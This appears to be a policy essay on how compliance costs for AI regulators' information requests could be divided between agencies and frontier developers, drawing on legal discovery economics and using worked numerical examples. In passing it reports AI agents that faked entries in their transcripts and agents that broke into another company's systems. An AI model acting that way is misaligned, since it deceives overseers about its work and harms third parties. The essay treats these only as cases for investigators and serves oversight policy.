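In *Law's Information Revolution as Procedural Reform*, Kobayashi (2014) gives the example of a plaintiff who is suing for $200,000 and has a 25% chance of winning without discovery, so the claim is worth $50,000. The plaintiff then decides how many of the defendant's files to have searched.

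| | Plaintiff pays both sides' costs | Plaintiff pays only its own |
|---|---|---|
| Expected judgment after discovery | $84,080 | $90,023 |
| Total cost of discovery | $5,184 | $26,241 |

The wider search adds $5,943 to the expected judgment and $21,057 to the total cost, or about $3.50 for each extra dollar the plaintiff expects to win. The plaintiff still goes ahead, because its own costs rise by only $1,967.

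A judge could refuse the wider search, but would have to estimate what the unseen documents are worth to the plaintiff's case, and the plaintiff knows more about that. Cooter and Rubinfeld point out that if the plaintiff has to pay, the judge only has to decide whether the defendant's stated costs are reasonable. They prefer a rule under which the responder pays up to a set level and the requester pays beyond it.

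### Requests made to impose costs

A plaintiff may also want the defendant to bear the expense of responding. In 1989 John Setear, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, distinguished between the benefit a requester gets from information and the "impositional" benefit it gets from burdening its opponent. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, replied that judges can't reliably tell which benefit a request is meant to bring, so threatening to punish abusive requests has little force. According to Elliott, Easterbrook wanted the costs shifted to the requester automatically.

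The burden is useful to the requester because most lawsuits settle, and a defendant who expects to spend $100,000 on discovery will pay extra to settle first. Cooter and Rubinfeld calculate that if the two sides split the savings from settling equally, each extra dollar of discovery cost for the defendant raises the settlement by 50 cents.

In one version of Kobayashi's example, the plaintiff demands a search of all the defendant's files but plans to read only a small part of the results. The expected judgment is still $90,023, but the settlement rises to $245,277, more than the plaintiff could win at trial. This works only if the defendant believes the plaintiff would carry out the threat, for instance because the plaintiff has a reputation for doing so.

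Charging the requester removes this tactic, because a plaintiff could then only threaten to spend its own money. In Kobayashi's example, the settlement drops to $81,487, slightly below the expected judgment of $84,080, because it is now the plaintiff who saves money by avoiding discovery.

It's hard to know how often plaintiffs do this. Elliott reports that a General Electric executive said the company made 90% of its settlement decisions to avoid discovery costs. This is a defendant's account of its own motives, and even if it's accurate, the plaintiffs may have wanted the documents.

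### How regulators differ from litigants

Plaintiffs and safety regulators differ most in what they gain from an answer. A plaintiff mostly wants money from the defendant, and that transfer doesn't make society richer. Cooter and Rubinfeld rely on this when they claim that charging requesters must increase social welfare. They reason that if a request costs more than it's worth to the plaintiff, it must be worth even less to society. But a safety regulator's request can be worth more to society than to the regulator, because information that prevents an accident helps many people whose gains don't appear in the regulator's accounts.

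Some lawsuits also benefit people outside the case. In *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse*, Lahav (2018) objects that the debate over discovery concentrates on private, mostly monetary costs and benefits and neglects the good that discovery does for outsiders. Lahav quotes the law professor Paul Carrington's remark that private litigants in America do much of what public officers do in other industrial countries. If these wider benefits are a reason to be cautious about charging private litigants, they are a stronger reason to be cautious about charging public officers.

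*The Law and Economics of Proportionality in Discovery* (Gelbach and Kobayashi, 2016) shows how charging the requester can backfire. In its example, a plaintiff is suing a construction company for a $100,000 injury. A large document request would raise the plaintiff's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, which is worth $25,000 to the plaintiff. Answering it would cost the company $30,000. The request is misuse by Cooter and Rubinfeld's test, and a plaintiff who had to pay for it wouldn't make it.

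But before the accident, the company could have prevented the injury by spending $40,000 to protect pedestrians near its site. The company is optimistic about winning in court. Without the large request, it expects a lawsuit to cost it $25,000, made up of $15,000 in other legal costs and a 10% chance of losing $100,000. With the request, it expects the lawsuit to cost $60,000, because it must spend $30,000 on answering and its chance of losing the case rises to 15%. It therefore spends the $40,000 on protection only if it would have to pay for discovery in a lawsuit. Charging the plaintiff avoids $30,000 of document work but leads to a $100,000 injury.

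Gelbach and Kobayashi call the example "highly contrived". Most of its effect comes from the burden of answering, since document work accounts for $30,000 of the $35,000 that the request adds to the company's expected loss. A regulator that can fine companies doesn't need to use paperwork as a penalty, because a $30,000 fine would deter just as well and waste much less effort. But the broader point still holds for regulators. A requester that has to pay will skip some questions worth asking if its own gain is smaller than the public's.

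A regulator could also overvalue information. *Back to the Future* (Redish and McNamara, 2011) describes a plaintiff's lawyer in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) who sent 39 written questions and admitted that one reason for asking about witnesses' oral statements was to make sure he had "overlooked nothing". An official who would be blamed for missing a dangerous model has a similar reason to ask for everything, and gets little credit for the engineering hours that a narrower request would save.

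Regulators can also gain leverage from the burden their requests impose, though less directly than plaintiffs do. A company might accept new safety commitments to end an expensive investigation, even if it thinks it would win in the end. The company can't respond with burdensome demands of its own, as a defendant in a lawsuit can. But the European Commission sent its August 2026 requests to more than 30 companies at once, which looks more like gathering information than pressuring one target. A public institute that depends on voluntary access has almost no such leverage.

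When access is voluntary, the two sides can also bargain, which the model assumes they don't. A developer can offer UK AISI a cheaper test than the one it asked for, and the institute could get more access by offering to pay. Elliott makes a similar point about lawsuits, where a requester willing to pay could obtain documents that a judge considers unnecessary. If a developer kept refusing after the institute had offered to cover the developer's costs, that would suggest cost wasn't the developer's real objection.

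### Too many requests or too few

These differences can go into the same formula. Let B be the value of an answer to the public and A the value the agency places on it. A request is worth making if B is greater than Δr + Δc. An agency that asks for free will make the request whenever A is greater than Δr, while an agency that pays the developer's costs will make it only if A is greater than Δr + Δc. Charging therefore gives exactly the right result if A equals B, but it can do more harm than good if A is much smaller than B.

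Suppose an agency investigating an incident like the attack on Hugging Face counts only half of each answer's value to the public. The figures are invented.

| Request | Worth to the public | Worth as the agency counts it | Agency's cost | Developer's cost | Worth making? | Made if free? | Made if charged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident log | $400,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
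| Sample of transcripts | $200,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $120,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| All other transcripts | $60,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | No | Yes | No |

When requests are free, the agency makes an unnecessary request for all the other transcripts, which wastes $160,000. Having to pay prevents that request but also leads the agency to skip the sample, which loses $70,000. After subtracting both sides' costs, the public gains $350,000 if the agency pays and $260,000 if requests are free, so charging the agency works better here.

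Now suppose the sample is worth $600,000 to the public and the agency counts only a fifth of the public's benefit. The agency values the sample at $120,000, which is less than the $130,000 it would have to pay in total if charged, so it doesn't request the sample. It values the other transcripts at $12,000 and wouldn't request them even if they were free. Making requests free now gives the ideal result, worth $820,000, and charging the agency reduces that value by $470,000.

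Which case is more realistic depends on the request. The gap between A and B is probably widest after a serious incident. METR's discovery that some agents had faked entries in their transcripts is useful to every developer and tester that relies on such records, but an agency focused on one company might count little of that wider benefit. For routine paperwork about a single company's compliance, most of the benefit probably falls within the agency's remit. A charge is therefore less likely to do damage for broad routine demands than for incident investigations. This assumes that the agency weighs its budget against the value of the information, as a litigant would, which is far from certain for a public body.

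### What would be fair

Redish and McNamara argue that the requester should pay because the requester benefits. They rely on quantum meruit, an old legal doctrine under which someone who asks for a service and receives it may owe its reasonable value even without having signed a contract. In discovery, the responder does the requester's research and then hands over evidence that may be used against the responder. Redish and McNamara say a company's spending on its own defense is different because the company controls that spending and benefits from it.

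They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since a responder acts under threat of sanctions, but they think this makes the unfairness worse. Elliott has a sharper objection to charging the requester. The requester says that the other side has already wronged it and that it needs the documents to put this right. If the claim is valid, charging the victim for the evidence "adds insult to injury", as if a bank robber billed the bank for returning its money. Since nobody knows at the start whether the claim is valid, Elliott prefers to settle the costs later. For example, a plaintiff might owe the discovery costs if it turns down a settlement offer and then wins less in court.

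Elliott's reply works well for an investigation into a suspected breach. If a developer ignored its own safety framework, it would be strange for taxpayers to pay for the investigation that proved it. The reply is weaker for a routine test of a model that has harmed no one, or for a market study like the FTC's, which doesn't start from an accusation. Deciding who pays after the findings are in would also give regulators a bad incentive, because an agency that had to pay only when it found nothing wrong would save money by finding something. And a clean result can be worth paying for, as when a fire inspector confirms that the sprinklers work.

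When a public body requests information, the main beneficiary is the public. Redish and McNamara accept that when society as a whole gains from a lawsuit, it is fair to spread the cost among everyone who gains, and they suggest a tax-financed public fund to subsidize discovery. On their reasoning, taxpayers should reimburse the developer, and a nonprofit like METR shouldn't have to pay for work that benefits everybody. But the developer also benefits, since a company in California can point to an SB 813 audit if someone sues it, and a good test result may reassure its customers. The beneficiary argument therefore supports dividing the bill, but it doesn't determine the proportions.

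The fairness argument for charging developers is that they create the risk. A company that trains a model that can carry out cyberattacks exposes other people to harm, and nobody would need to test the model if the company hadn't built it. Robert Bone, a law professor whom Elliott quotes, compares a requester in discovery to a polluting factory because both push costs onto others, and the comparison fits a frontier developer at least as well.

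Redish and McNamara would charge whoever is best placed to weigh the costs and reduce them, an idea from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In a lawsuit they think this is the requester, because the scope of the request drives the cost and the responder can only react. But a frontier developer can plan for requests, because it knows they will keep coming and decides years in advance how to log and store what its models do. OpenAI took three attempts to assemble the transcripts that METR's investigators needed. If developers pay for their own searches, they have a reason to keep records that are easy to search. Reimbursing them in full would remove most of that reason.

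The risk argument supports charging a developer for checks on the danger it has created, but not for every question an official might ask. Documents about cloud partnerships, for example, are of little use in judging whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Even on safety questions, the argument sets no upper limit, because a developer that creates a serious risk can still receive a request that isn't worth answering.

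Another argument is that everyone owes the public evidence. Courts can summon ordinary people to testify, and usually pay them no more than a small fee and expenses. On this view, a regulator shouldn't have to pay for facts that a company already has a duty to provide. But complying may take a company months of engineering time, compared with the day's work a witness may lose. The duty to answer also doesn't settle who pays, since jurors perform a public duty and often receive some payment for it. Elliott cites a 1978 US appeals court ruling which noted that judges may make an agency reimburse a company once the burden of complying with its subpoena becomes unreasonable.

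Redish and McNamara go further and argue that the responder-pays presumption violates the US Constitution. They say it takes property without due process because it makes a defendant spend money over an accusation that no court has yet tested. Courts still apply the presumption. The argument would also fit poorly with standing duties such as California's regular risk summaries, which the legislature imposed on every large developer without accusing any of them, much as it requires people to file tax returns at their own expense.

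Their complaint about a lack of openness fits AI laws better. They call the presumption a hidden subsidy because no legislature openly debated whether one side should fund the other's research. Most current AI laws and bills also don't specify who pays for answering. Lawmakers could fix this by stating a rule, whichever one they choose.

Finally, large developers can afford to pay. In 1976 a US appeals court refused to make the tax authorities cover about $1,305 in copying costs because the sum was minimal for a "billion dollar company". A company in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act has more than $5 billion in revenue, so a $400,000 bill for tokens, like the one from METR's investigation, would be at most 0.008% of its revenue and a much smaller burden than it would be for a nonprofit.

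Cooter and Rubinfeld note that when requesters in lawsuits can't afford to pay, lawyers will often cover the costs of a promising case in return for a share of the winnings. That doesn't help METR or UK AISI, because they have no winnings to share.

However, a developer's wealth is a poor guide to which requests are worth making. Redish and McNamara report Calabresi's point that charging the rich makes a cost easier to bear but does nothing to discourage whatever causes it. If an answer is worth $10,000 and costs $200,000 to produce, producing it wastes $190,000 however rich the company is. Money also can't replace everything a request uses up. If only three people understand a training system, even a company with billions in revenue can't have them answer an auditor and fix a failing training run at the same time.

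### Padded bills and poor answers

If the requester pays, the developer has less reason to keep the bill down. It may even want a large one, to discourage further questions. Cooter and Rubinfeld note that a responder could hire a more expensive lawyer or waste time gathering documents, but they expect that reimbursing only "reasonable" costs would reduce this. Redish and McNamara suggest that the parties could set out the expected costs before the work begins, and that the court could cap reimbursement at the market value of the work.

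Elliott thinks inflated costs are a smaller danger than needless requests, because it's easier to impose costs with a broad request than to inflate the cost of answering one, and because judges regularly review lawyers' fees and so are better at spotting inflated costs. Elliott offers this as a correction to Cooter and Rubinfeld, although they had already argued that judges can check a stated cost more easily than they can estimate the value of information.

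This is convincing for outside lawyers' invoices and for computing power at list prices, but much less so for a researcher's lost time or a delayed release, which outsiders can hardly verify. A rule could exclude these costs from reimbursement, but the requester would then pay only part of the cost of its request and might still ask for too much.

A developer can also pad an estimate, which may be harder to catch than a padded bill. Suppose an answer is worth $100,000 to an agency and would cost $60,000 in total. If the developer quotes $120,000, the agency drops the request, and no judge reviews an invoice because the work is never done. Setting out the expected costs in advance, as Redish and McNamara propose, would help only if someone independent could check the estimate. METR had no such check on OpenAI's claim about the broader dataset.

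Paying for an answer doesn't guarantee a good one, either. A responder gains if its search misses damaging files and hides the rest among irrelevant ones, and Kobayashi finds that charging the requester doesn't remove this incentive. In one version of his example, a careless search lowers the plaintiff's expected judgment from $90,023 to $73,468. OpenAI's early transcripts for METR were also incomplete, though that may well have been an honest mistake in a difficult search. Under a requester-pays rule, METR would have had to pay for the incomplete set and then pay more for the better one, unless it could withhold payment until the answer was complete.

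## Sharing the cost above a threshold

A threshold rule is a compromise between asking for too much and asking for too little. Cooter and Rubinfeld prefer such a rule for lawsuits and worked out a formula for setting the threshold.

### The two-part rule in lawsuits

Under this rule, the responder pays its own compliance costs up to a "switching point", and the requester pays the reasonable cost of any further work. The rule is meant to stop wasteful requests, which only requires the requester to pay for the next piece of work it asks for. It is also meant to keep settlements close to what a fully informed court would award. How close they come depends on each side's total costs, because a party that expects discovery to be expensive will accept a worse deal to avoid it.

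Suppose the plaintiff's requests cost the defendant $2,000 to answer, while the defendant's requests cost the plaintiff $1,000. If each side pays for its own answers, discovery costs the defendant $1,000 more than the plaintiff. At 50 cents for each extra dollar, this difference pushes the settlement up by $500. If each side paid for everything it requested, the costs would swap over and the settlement would be $500 too low. The switching point, α, is therefore half the sum of both sides' compliance costs:

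α = ($2,000 + $1,000) / 2 = $1,500

The defendant pays $1,500 of its $2,000 bill. The plaintiff pays the other $500 plus its own $1,000, so each side spends $1,500 and neither has a bargaining advantage.

The court has to set α without looking at the case's actual costs. Otherwise, an extra request that cost the defendant $200 would raise α by $100, and the plaintiff would pay only the other $100. A plaintiff who thought the answer was worth $150 would ask for it, even though it cost $200 to produce. With α fixed at $1,500, the plaintiff would pay the full $200 and wouldn't ask. Cooter and Rubinfeld suggest that courts use the average costs of similar past cases.

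They write that each side then faces the full cost of its next request, but in their example only the plaintiff does. The plaintiff has spent $1,000 answering the defendant's requests, which is below the switching point, so the defendant could demand another $500 of work for free. The rule therefore restrains a party only after its requests have become expensive to answer.

Cooter and Rubinfeld acknowledge that their rule would be harder to administer than charging the requester for everything. But they expect it to meet less political resistance and to be easier on plaintiffs with little money. Both advantages probably apply to regulators too, since a legislature is more likely to accept an occasional bill for a very large request than a bill for every letter an agency sends.

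### A version for regulators and developers

There appears to be no published proposal to apply the two-part rule to AI developers, so the version here is an illustration. Let C be the developer's reasonable compliance cost, T the threshold, and s the requester's share of the cost above the threshold. The requester pays

s × max(0, C − T)

and the developer pays the rest. The term max(0, C − T) is the amount by which the cost exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. With a threshold of $500,000, two requests would work out like this:

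| Cost of answering | Requester's share above the threshold | Requester pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | All (s = 1) | $0 | $400,000 |
| $400,000 | Half (s = 0.5) | $0 | $400,000 |
| $900,000 | All (s = 1) | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| $900,000 | Half (s = 0.5) | $200,000 | $700,000 |

When s is 1, the developer never pays more than $500,000, which makes its costs predictable. But once the work passes $500,000, the developer has no financial reason to do it cheaply. When s is 0.5, each side pays 50 cents of every dollar above $500,000, so both have some reason to keep the request small and the work efficient.

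A half share also suits an agency that counts only part of an answer's value to the public. If the agency counts half of that value and pays half of the developer's cost, the two distortions roughly cancel out. They don't cancel exactly because the agency still pays all of its own costs. Nobody can measure how much of the public benefit an agency counts, either, so I think this supports a share between zero and one but not any particular number.

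The threshold may be easier to get right. In the invented investigation used earlier to compare free and charged requests, the incident log cost the developer $40,000, the sample of transcripts $120,000 and the remaining transcripts $200,000. Only the first two were worth requesting. If the agency makes its requests in that order, and pays all costs above a single threshold for the three combined, any threshold between about $70,000 and $350,000 leads it to request the log and the sample and skip the rest, which is the ideal result. The public then gains $420,000, compared with $350,000 if the agency pays for everything and $260,000 if it pays for nothing.

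In the second version of that example, where the agency counted only a fifth of the public's benefit, any threshold above $50,000 gives the ideal result. So lawmakers might not need to know the right threshold precisely, as long as the most useful requests are fairly cheap and the wasteful ones are expensive.

The order of the requests matters, though. With a threshold of $200,000, an agency that requested the bulk transcripts first would spend the whole free allowance on them and then decide that the sample was too expensive. A careful agency would avoid this mistake if it knew in advance which material was valuable. METR's investigators didn't know, and the faked transcript entries were discovered only at the end.

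### Where to set the threshold

Cooter and Rubinfeld's formula for α doesn't work for a regulator, because the regulator makes demands of the developer but doesn't have to answer any. Since the regulator has no compliance costs, the formula sets the threshold at half the developer's average cost, and there is no good reason for that figure. Including the regulator's expenses would make the formula worse, because the more the regulator spent on reading the answers, the higher the threshold and the developer's bill would be.

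The formula equalizes the two sides' costs, which matters in a lawsuit because they are bargaining over a sum of money. Safety regulators also mostly don't have that problem. Cooter and Rubinfeld say that stopping wasteful requests depends on who pays for the next dollar of work, which has no necessary connection to equal costs. Lawmakers can therefore choose T on other grounds, as long as the requests they worry about cost enough to exceed it.

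#### Past averages

The most natural starting point is the average cost of similar requests, which Cooter and Rubinfeld recommend for courts. Courts handle thousands of similar cases, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they don't publish their full costs. A legislature that wanted to use averages would first have to make developers report their costs for a few years.

An average can also drift upward. If regulators send very broad requests this year, next year's average rises, and so does the amount they can request for free. Using the median would help, because a few very large requests would barely change it.

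Costs will also change for technical reasons. *Automated Compliance* (2026) argues that AI progress will make some compliance tasks cheaper. If AI tools cut the cost of answering a typical broad request from $600,000 to $300,000 while the threshold stayed at $500,000, a request that used to cost the regulator $100,000 would cost it nothing. That is fine if the request is worth making at the lower price, but the regulator could also add $200,000 of work without paying anything. Investigations that use AI agents to read millions of words may instead become more expensive. A threshold based on past costs would need updating about once a year.

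#### The money at stake

*Capping E-Discovery Costs* (Mazanec, 2014) proposes limiting what the responder pays for electronic discovery to half the value of the claim. In a $100,000 lawsuit, the responder would pay the first $50,000 and the requester would pay the rest. This would keep the cost of small lawsuits in proportion to the amount at stake, and both sides could work out the limit early.

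An information request usually has no claim attached to it. The closest equivalent is the largest fine the regulator could impose, but that is too high to be useful. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, a threshold of half the maximum fine under the EU AI Act would be €300 million, more than any plausible request would cost.

#### The developer's size

A threshold could rise with the developer's revenue, as the largest fines under the AI Act already do, on the argument that large developers can afford to pay more. A threshold of 0.01% of annual revenue would be $500,000 for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

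Revenue is a poor measure of a developer's size when the developer spends heavily on research and sells little. A company that only just fell under the FRONTIER Act, with about $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending, would have a threshold of about $5,000, so the regulator would have to pay for almost any serious request. Using development spending instead would give a threshold of $100,000, which seems more sensible for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

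Either measure makes it more expensive to ask a small company the same question than a large one. This might lead regulators to concentrate on the largest developers. That would be reasonable if those companies had the most dangerous models, but a smaller developer can also train a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks.

#### The type of demand

Since 2006, US federal court rules have explicitly allowed judges to shift the cost of producing electronic data that is "not reasonably accessible", according to *Discovery Cost Shifting* (2015). Mazanec also describes a proposal by Judge Hedges under which the responder would pay for material relevant to a claim or defense, and the requester would pay for any broader search it could justify.

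The free category could include documents the law already requires AI developers to keep, answers to routine questions, and ordinary API access for testing. The regulator would pay some or all of the cost when it asked a developer to build a new dataset or a special version of a model. Regulators would have a rough idea before sending a request whether they would have to pay, and cost would not deter them from asking for existing records.

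Sharing costs this way would reward poor record-keeping, since a company with disorganized transcripts could call assembling them a special project and bill the regulator. A law could prevent this by listing the records that developers must keep in searchable form and treating those records as accessible even if the company hasn't kept them that way.

#### An annual total

The threshold could also apply to everything one regulator asks of one developer in a year. If s were 1, the developer would then know the most that regulator's requests could cost it that year. The regulator could spread its free allowance across many small requests or use it all on one investigation.

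The drawback is that a regulator could use up the allowance by September and then have to pay for its most important request of the year after a serious incident in October. Separate allowances for several regulators would also add up. If the European Commission and New York's oversight office each had a $500,000 allowance, a developer could owe $1 million in a year before either of them paid anything. A shared allowance would avoid this, but it would give each regulator a reason to send its requests before the other did.

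The annual threshold should probably be higher for companies that choose more demanding supervision. METR's overview of frontier AI rules quotes EU guidelines under which developers that don't follow an approved code of practice may receive more requests for information and model access. If the threshold were the same for everyone, the Commission would start paying sooner for companies that had declined to sign the code, even though their choice had made the extra requests necessary.

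An annual total with a separate allowance for serious incidents looks like the most workable of these options. It doesn't require measuring the developer's size or judging each type of document. A regulator would also find it harder to avoid the charge by splitting up its requests.

### How each side could game the rule

The most obvious weakness is that requests below the threshold are still free to the requester, so the rule does nothing to discourage wasteful ones. Redish and McNamara complain that even the strongest supporters of cost-shifting base their proposals on the presumption that the responder pays, and so leave it in place in the large majority of cases. With a threshold of $500,000, most requests to frontier developers might never require the requester to pay.

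This is partly deliberate, since the free allowance protects basic questions. But many cheap requests can add up. The Commission's August 2026 questions cost 30 companies about $1 million in total, at a rough estimate of $33,500 each, yet no company came close to the threshold. The Commission could instead apply one threshold to the combined cost. It would then pay about $505,000, or some $17,000 to each company. I doubt such small sums would justify checking 30 sets of invoices, but a request that cost each company several hundred thousand dollars might.

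#### Splitting requests

A regulator facing a $400,000 charge for a $900,000 request could send two requests that cost $450,000 each and pay nothing. This could happen without bad faith, because investigators often ask follow-up questions after reading the first answers.

Applying the threshold to the total cost of related requests, over either a calendar year or a whole investigation, would make it harder for a regulator to stay below it by splitting requests. A calendar-year total is simpler, but a regulator could still send half of its questions in December and half in January. A total for each investigation avoids that problem, but the developer would argue that all the questions belonged to one investigation and the regulator would argue that they didn't. A total over the previous 12 months, recalculated with each request, would count the December and January questions together and avoid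 most of the arguments about which questions are related.

Two agencies could also divide a large request between them. Lawmakers could count requests that one agency makes on behalf of another toward the second agency's total, but this would be hard to enforce if the agencies simply had similar interests.

#### Padding the bill

A threshold gives the developer a reason to overstate its costs, because a higher bill reaches the threshold sooner. Suppose answering a request costs $450,000 and the developer claims it cost $600,000. If the regulator pays everything above $500,000, it owes $100,000, and the developer's net cost falls to $350,000. If the regulator pays only half of the excess, the developer gains $50,000 from the same claim.

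Unlike submitting a false invoice, actually overspending loses a developer money if the job should have cost less than the threshold. With a $500,000 threshold and s at 1, a developer that spent $600,000 on a $450,000 job would get $100,000 back and still be $50,000 worse off than if it had worked carefully. Above the threshold, the developer has less reason to limit its spending. Suppose a job should cost $600,000 and the developer lets the bill grow to $900,000 by hiring expensive lawyers to check everything twice. With s at 1, it pays $500,000 in either case, so the extra checking is free. With s at 0.5, its own bill rises from $550,000 to $700,000. This is a good reason to keep s below 1, even if the agency values information exactly as the public does.

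Norris (2018), in *One-Way Fee Shifting After Summary Judgment*, points out that the requester has some protection against padded costs because it can keep its request narrow. This works better in an ordinary lawsuit than with an AI developer. A regulator may not know which systems hold the data or how much work it takes to extract, so it can't easily narrow its request to limit the cost without the developer's help.

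#### Arguing about what is reasonable

Norris criticizes the current US practice, in which judges decide case by case whether to shift costs, because the parties have to argue first over whether the requester should pay and then over how much. A fixed threshold mostly removes the first argument. It also makes the second unnecessary for small requests, because nobody has to check a bill that is clearly below T. For a large request, the developer would have to prove the whole $900,000 cost, including the first $500,000, which it pays.

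Owen and Nolan, lawyers at Eversheds Sutherland, suggest avoiding such disputes with a flat fee, such as a fixed amount for each page the responder produces. A fee per page would be a bad idea for AI transcripts. OpenAI's agents wrote millions of words, and a company paid by the page could profit by handing over as many pages as possible, but would lose money on a difficult search that turned up three important ones.

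A price list for the work would be better. The regulator could publish an hourly rate for engineers and lawyers, a price for computing power, and standard charges for secure rooms and equipment. The parties would still argue about how many hours were necessary, but the hourly rates would be settled. The list would leave out release delays and lost business, so developers would recover less than their full cost, but that shortfall is justified because it produces a bill that someone can audit.

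An estimate agreed in advance could settle the number of hours, if an independent engineer checked large estimates. A developer that exceeded the estimate without a good reason would pay the excess itself. For lawsuits, Owen and Nolan propose that the parties estimate the volume of material from the number of people whose files need searching and then agree on limits.

#### Urgent investigations

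A regulator may not have time to wait for a cost estimate if a developer's AI agents have just broken into another company's systems. The developer could use a dispute over the cost to delay handing over logs that show whether the attack is continuing.

The simplest fix is to require the developer to answer first and settle the bill later. This would fit existing EU law, under which companies can be penalized simply for refusing an information request, according to *EU Begins Enforcing AI Act, Expanding Oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. But a regulator that expects a large bill might still narrow its questions, even if the bill comes months later. For serious incidents, it would be safer to suspend the charge or raise the threshold sharply, perhaps to $5 million.

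An exemption for urgent requests gives regulators a reason to call ordinary requests urgent. A law could limit the exemption to incidents that developers already have to report, and let a judge or an independent reviewer decide afterwards whether the request qualified. If it didn't, the regulator would owe whatever the normal rule required. This would be imperfect, but mistakenly charging a regulator for an emergency investigation would probably do more harm than mistakenly letting it have some work for free.

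### Co-payments, allowances and bills settled afterwards

The alternatives to a threshold differ mainly in when the requester starts to pay and what it has to pay for.

Owen and Nolan would have requesters pay 10% of the cost of every answer. They compare this to the small fee American patients pay to see a doctor, which slightly discourages unnecessary visits. The regulator would pay $40,000 for the $400,000 request and $90,000 for the $900,000 one, and it wouldn't save anything by splitting a request. The developer would have little reason to inflate the work because it would still pay 90% of the cost.

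Even a small charge can change what a requester asks for. In the invented investigation, the agency valued the bulk transcripts at $30,000 and would have spent $20,000 of its own money on them. A 10% co-payment would add $20,000 to that cost, so the agency would drop the request. The co-payment would add only $12,000 to the cost of the sample, so the agency would still ask for that. If it had valued the bulk transcripts at $45,000, it would have requested them despite the co-payment, but not if it had to pay the full cost above a $250,000 threshold.

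Limited courtroom experience supports this. In *Lubber v. Optari*, a 2012 case, Magistrate Judge Joe Brown wrote that requests drop significantly when the requester pays part of the cost. He thought both sides were using discovery to bludgeon each other and ordered each to pay half the production costs, according to CloudNine, a legal software company. This is one judge's impression of private litigants, who keep any money they save, and a public agency may react differently.

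A co-payment also requires an invoice for every request, including those that cost $2,000 to answer. With a threshold, the two sides can ignore most small bills. A scheme could combine the two, for example by charging 10% of costs between $100,000 and $500,000 and 50% above that, but this would make sense only if agencies turned out to send many wasteful requests in the middle range.

Elliott has proposed a free allowance with a slightly different purpose. The requester would get a limited amount of discovery for free and could then buy more, even if a judge had ruled the extra material unnecessary. Elliott argues that this is more generous to requesters than the current system, in which a judge's refusal ends the matter.

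I don't think a regulator should be able to pay to exceed a legal limit on its demands. Those limits protect trade secrets and employees' privacy as well as the company's money, and payment makes up only for the money. But payment above a threshold could help testers that rely on voluntary access. A developer might give UK AISI a set number of tokens, engineering hours and days with a model for free, and agree in advance on a price for more. Setting the allowance in tokens and hours would avoid some of the arguments about what they cost. The institute would still need the developer's consent, and a developer that wanted to hide something could refuse to sell the extra days.

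The last option is to wait until the investigation is over before dividing the cost. Under Norris's rule, a plaintiff whose whole case fails at summary judgment, when a judge rejects it without a trial, pays the difference between the defendant's discovery costs and its own. If the rule applied to regulators, one that spent $100,000 on an investigation and found no violation would pay $800,000 if the developer had spent $900,000 responding. The regulator would pay nothing if it found a violation.

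This makes speculative requests more expensive for the regulator than well-founded ones. A regulator that was 80% sure of finding a violation would expect to pay $160,000 on average, while one that was 10% sure would expect to pay $720,000. The developer also has less reason to pad its costs, because it doesn't know whether anyone will reimburse them. Nobody has to estimate in advance how useful the documents will be.

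Norris charges only losing plaintiffs, partly because rules that make whichever side loses pay can raise spending. Florida tried such a rule for medical malpractice cases in 1980, and defendants' spending on litigation more than doubled while it was in force. A two-way rule for AI, in which a developer found in violation also paid the regulator's costs, could also raise spending, since each side would expect the other to pay.

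Even the one-way rule would work badly for regulators. Norris would charge the plaintiff nothing if even one of its claims survived. Under the same rule, a regulator could avoid an $800,000 bill by finding one late form among hundreds of documents. Norris also lets plaintiffs escape the charge by dropping the case early, so a regulator could leave an investigation open for years. Norris doubts that judges would keep weak cases alive to spare plaintiffs the cost, because trials make more work for judges. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agency that investigates a company, decides whether it broke the rules, and pays if it didn't. Norris leaves open whether the rule should cover government lawsuits, since the government isn't trying to make a profit.

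A limited version could still work alongside a threshold. The regulator would pay its share above T when the developer delivered the answer. If an independent tribunal later found a serious violation, the developer would refund that share and so bear the full cost of the investigation. The refund could go to the national treasury rather than the regulator's budget, so that the regulator would pay the same amount whatever it found and would not be rewarded for finding a violation.

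## How a public body with a fixed budget responds to a price

Every form of cost-shifting relies on the requester asking for less when it has to pay. A company does this because its owners keep whatever it saves. A regulator has no owners, its officials can't keep what they save, and it earns nothing when it prevents an accident. Its income usually comes as a lump sum from the legislature, which Miller and Moe list as one of the differences from firms in their summary of the economics of bureaucracy. The effect of a charge therefore depends on what officials want and on what happens to the money they don't spend.

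### What officials respond to

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that officials try to maximize their agency's budget. Salary, reputation and power grow with the budget, and so does a public-spirited official's ability to change things. In his model, the agency offers the legislature a year's work for a single sum, which the legislature can only accept or refuse. The agency can therefore ask for as much as the work is worth to the legislature, provided that this covers the cost.

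Let Q be the number of investigations in a year, and suppose one more is worth a − bQ to the legislature. The largest budget the agency can get is then

B = aQ − (b/2)Q²

Niskanen lets costs rise with output, but it's simpler to suppose that every investigation costs the agency the same amount, c. The agency takes on more investigations until its budget stops growing, at Q = a/b, or only just covers the cost, at Q = 2(a − c)/b, whichever comes first.

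In an invented example, the first investigation is worth about $200,000 to the legislature, and each further one is worth $1,000 less than the one before. Each investigation costs a developer $30,000 to answer.

| | Low-cost agency | High-cost agency |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's own cost per investigation | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Investigations if requests are free | 200 | 160 |
| Investigations if the agency pays the developers | 200 | 100 |
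| Ideal number, counting both sides' costs | 110 | 50 |

The low-cost agency gets a budget of $20 million for work that needs only $12 million. If it has to reimburse developers, it pays them $6 million out of the $8 million it was wasting, and asks for just as much as before. The high-cost agency has nothing to spare, so it cuts 60 investigations. An agency that weighed the value of each investigation against its cost would cut only 30. (These are the numbers after the legislature has adjusted the budget. In the first year, the old budget of $19.2 million would pay for 128 investigations.)

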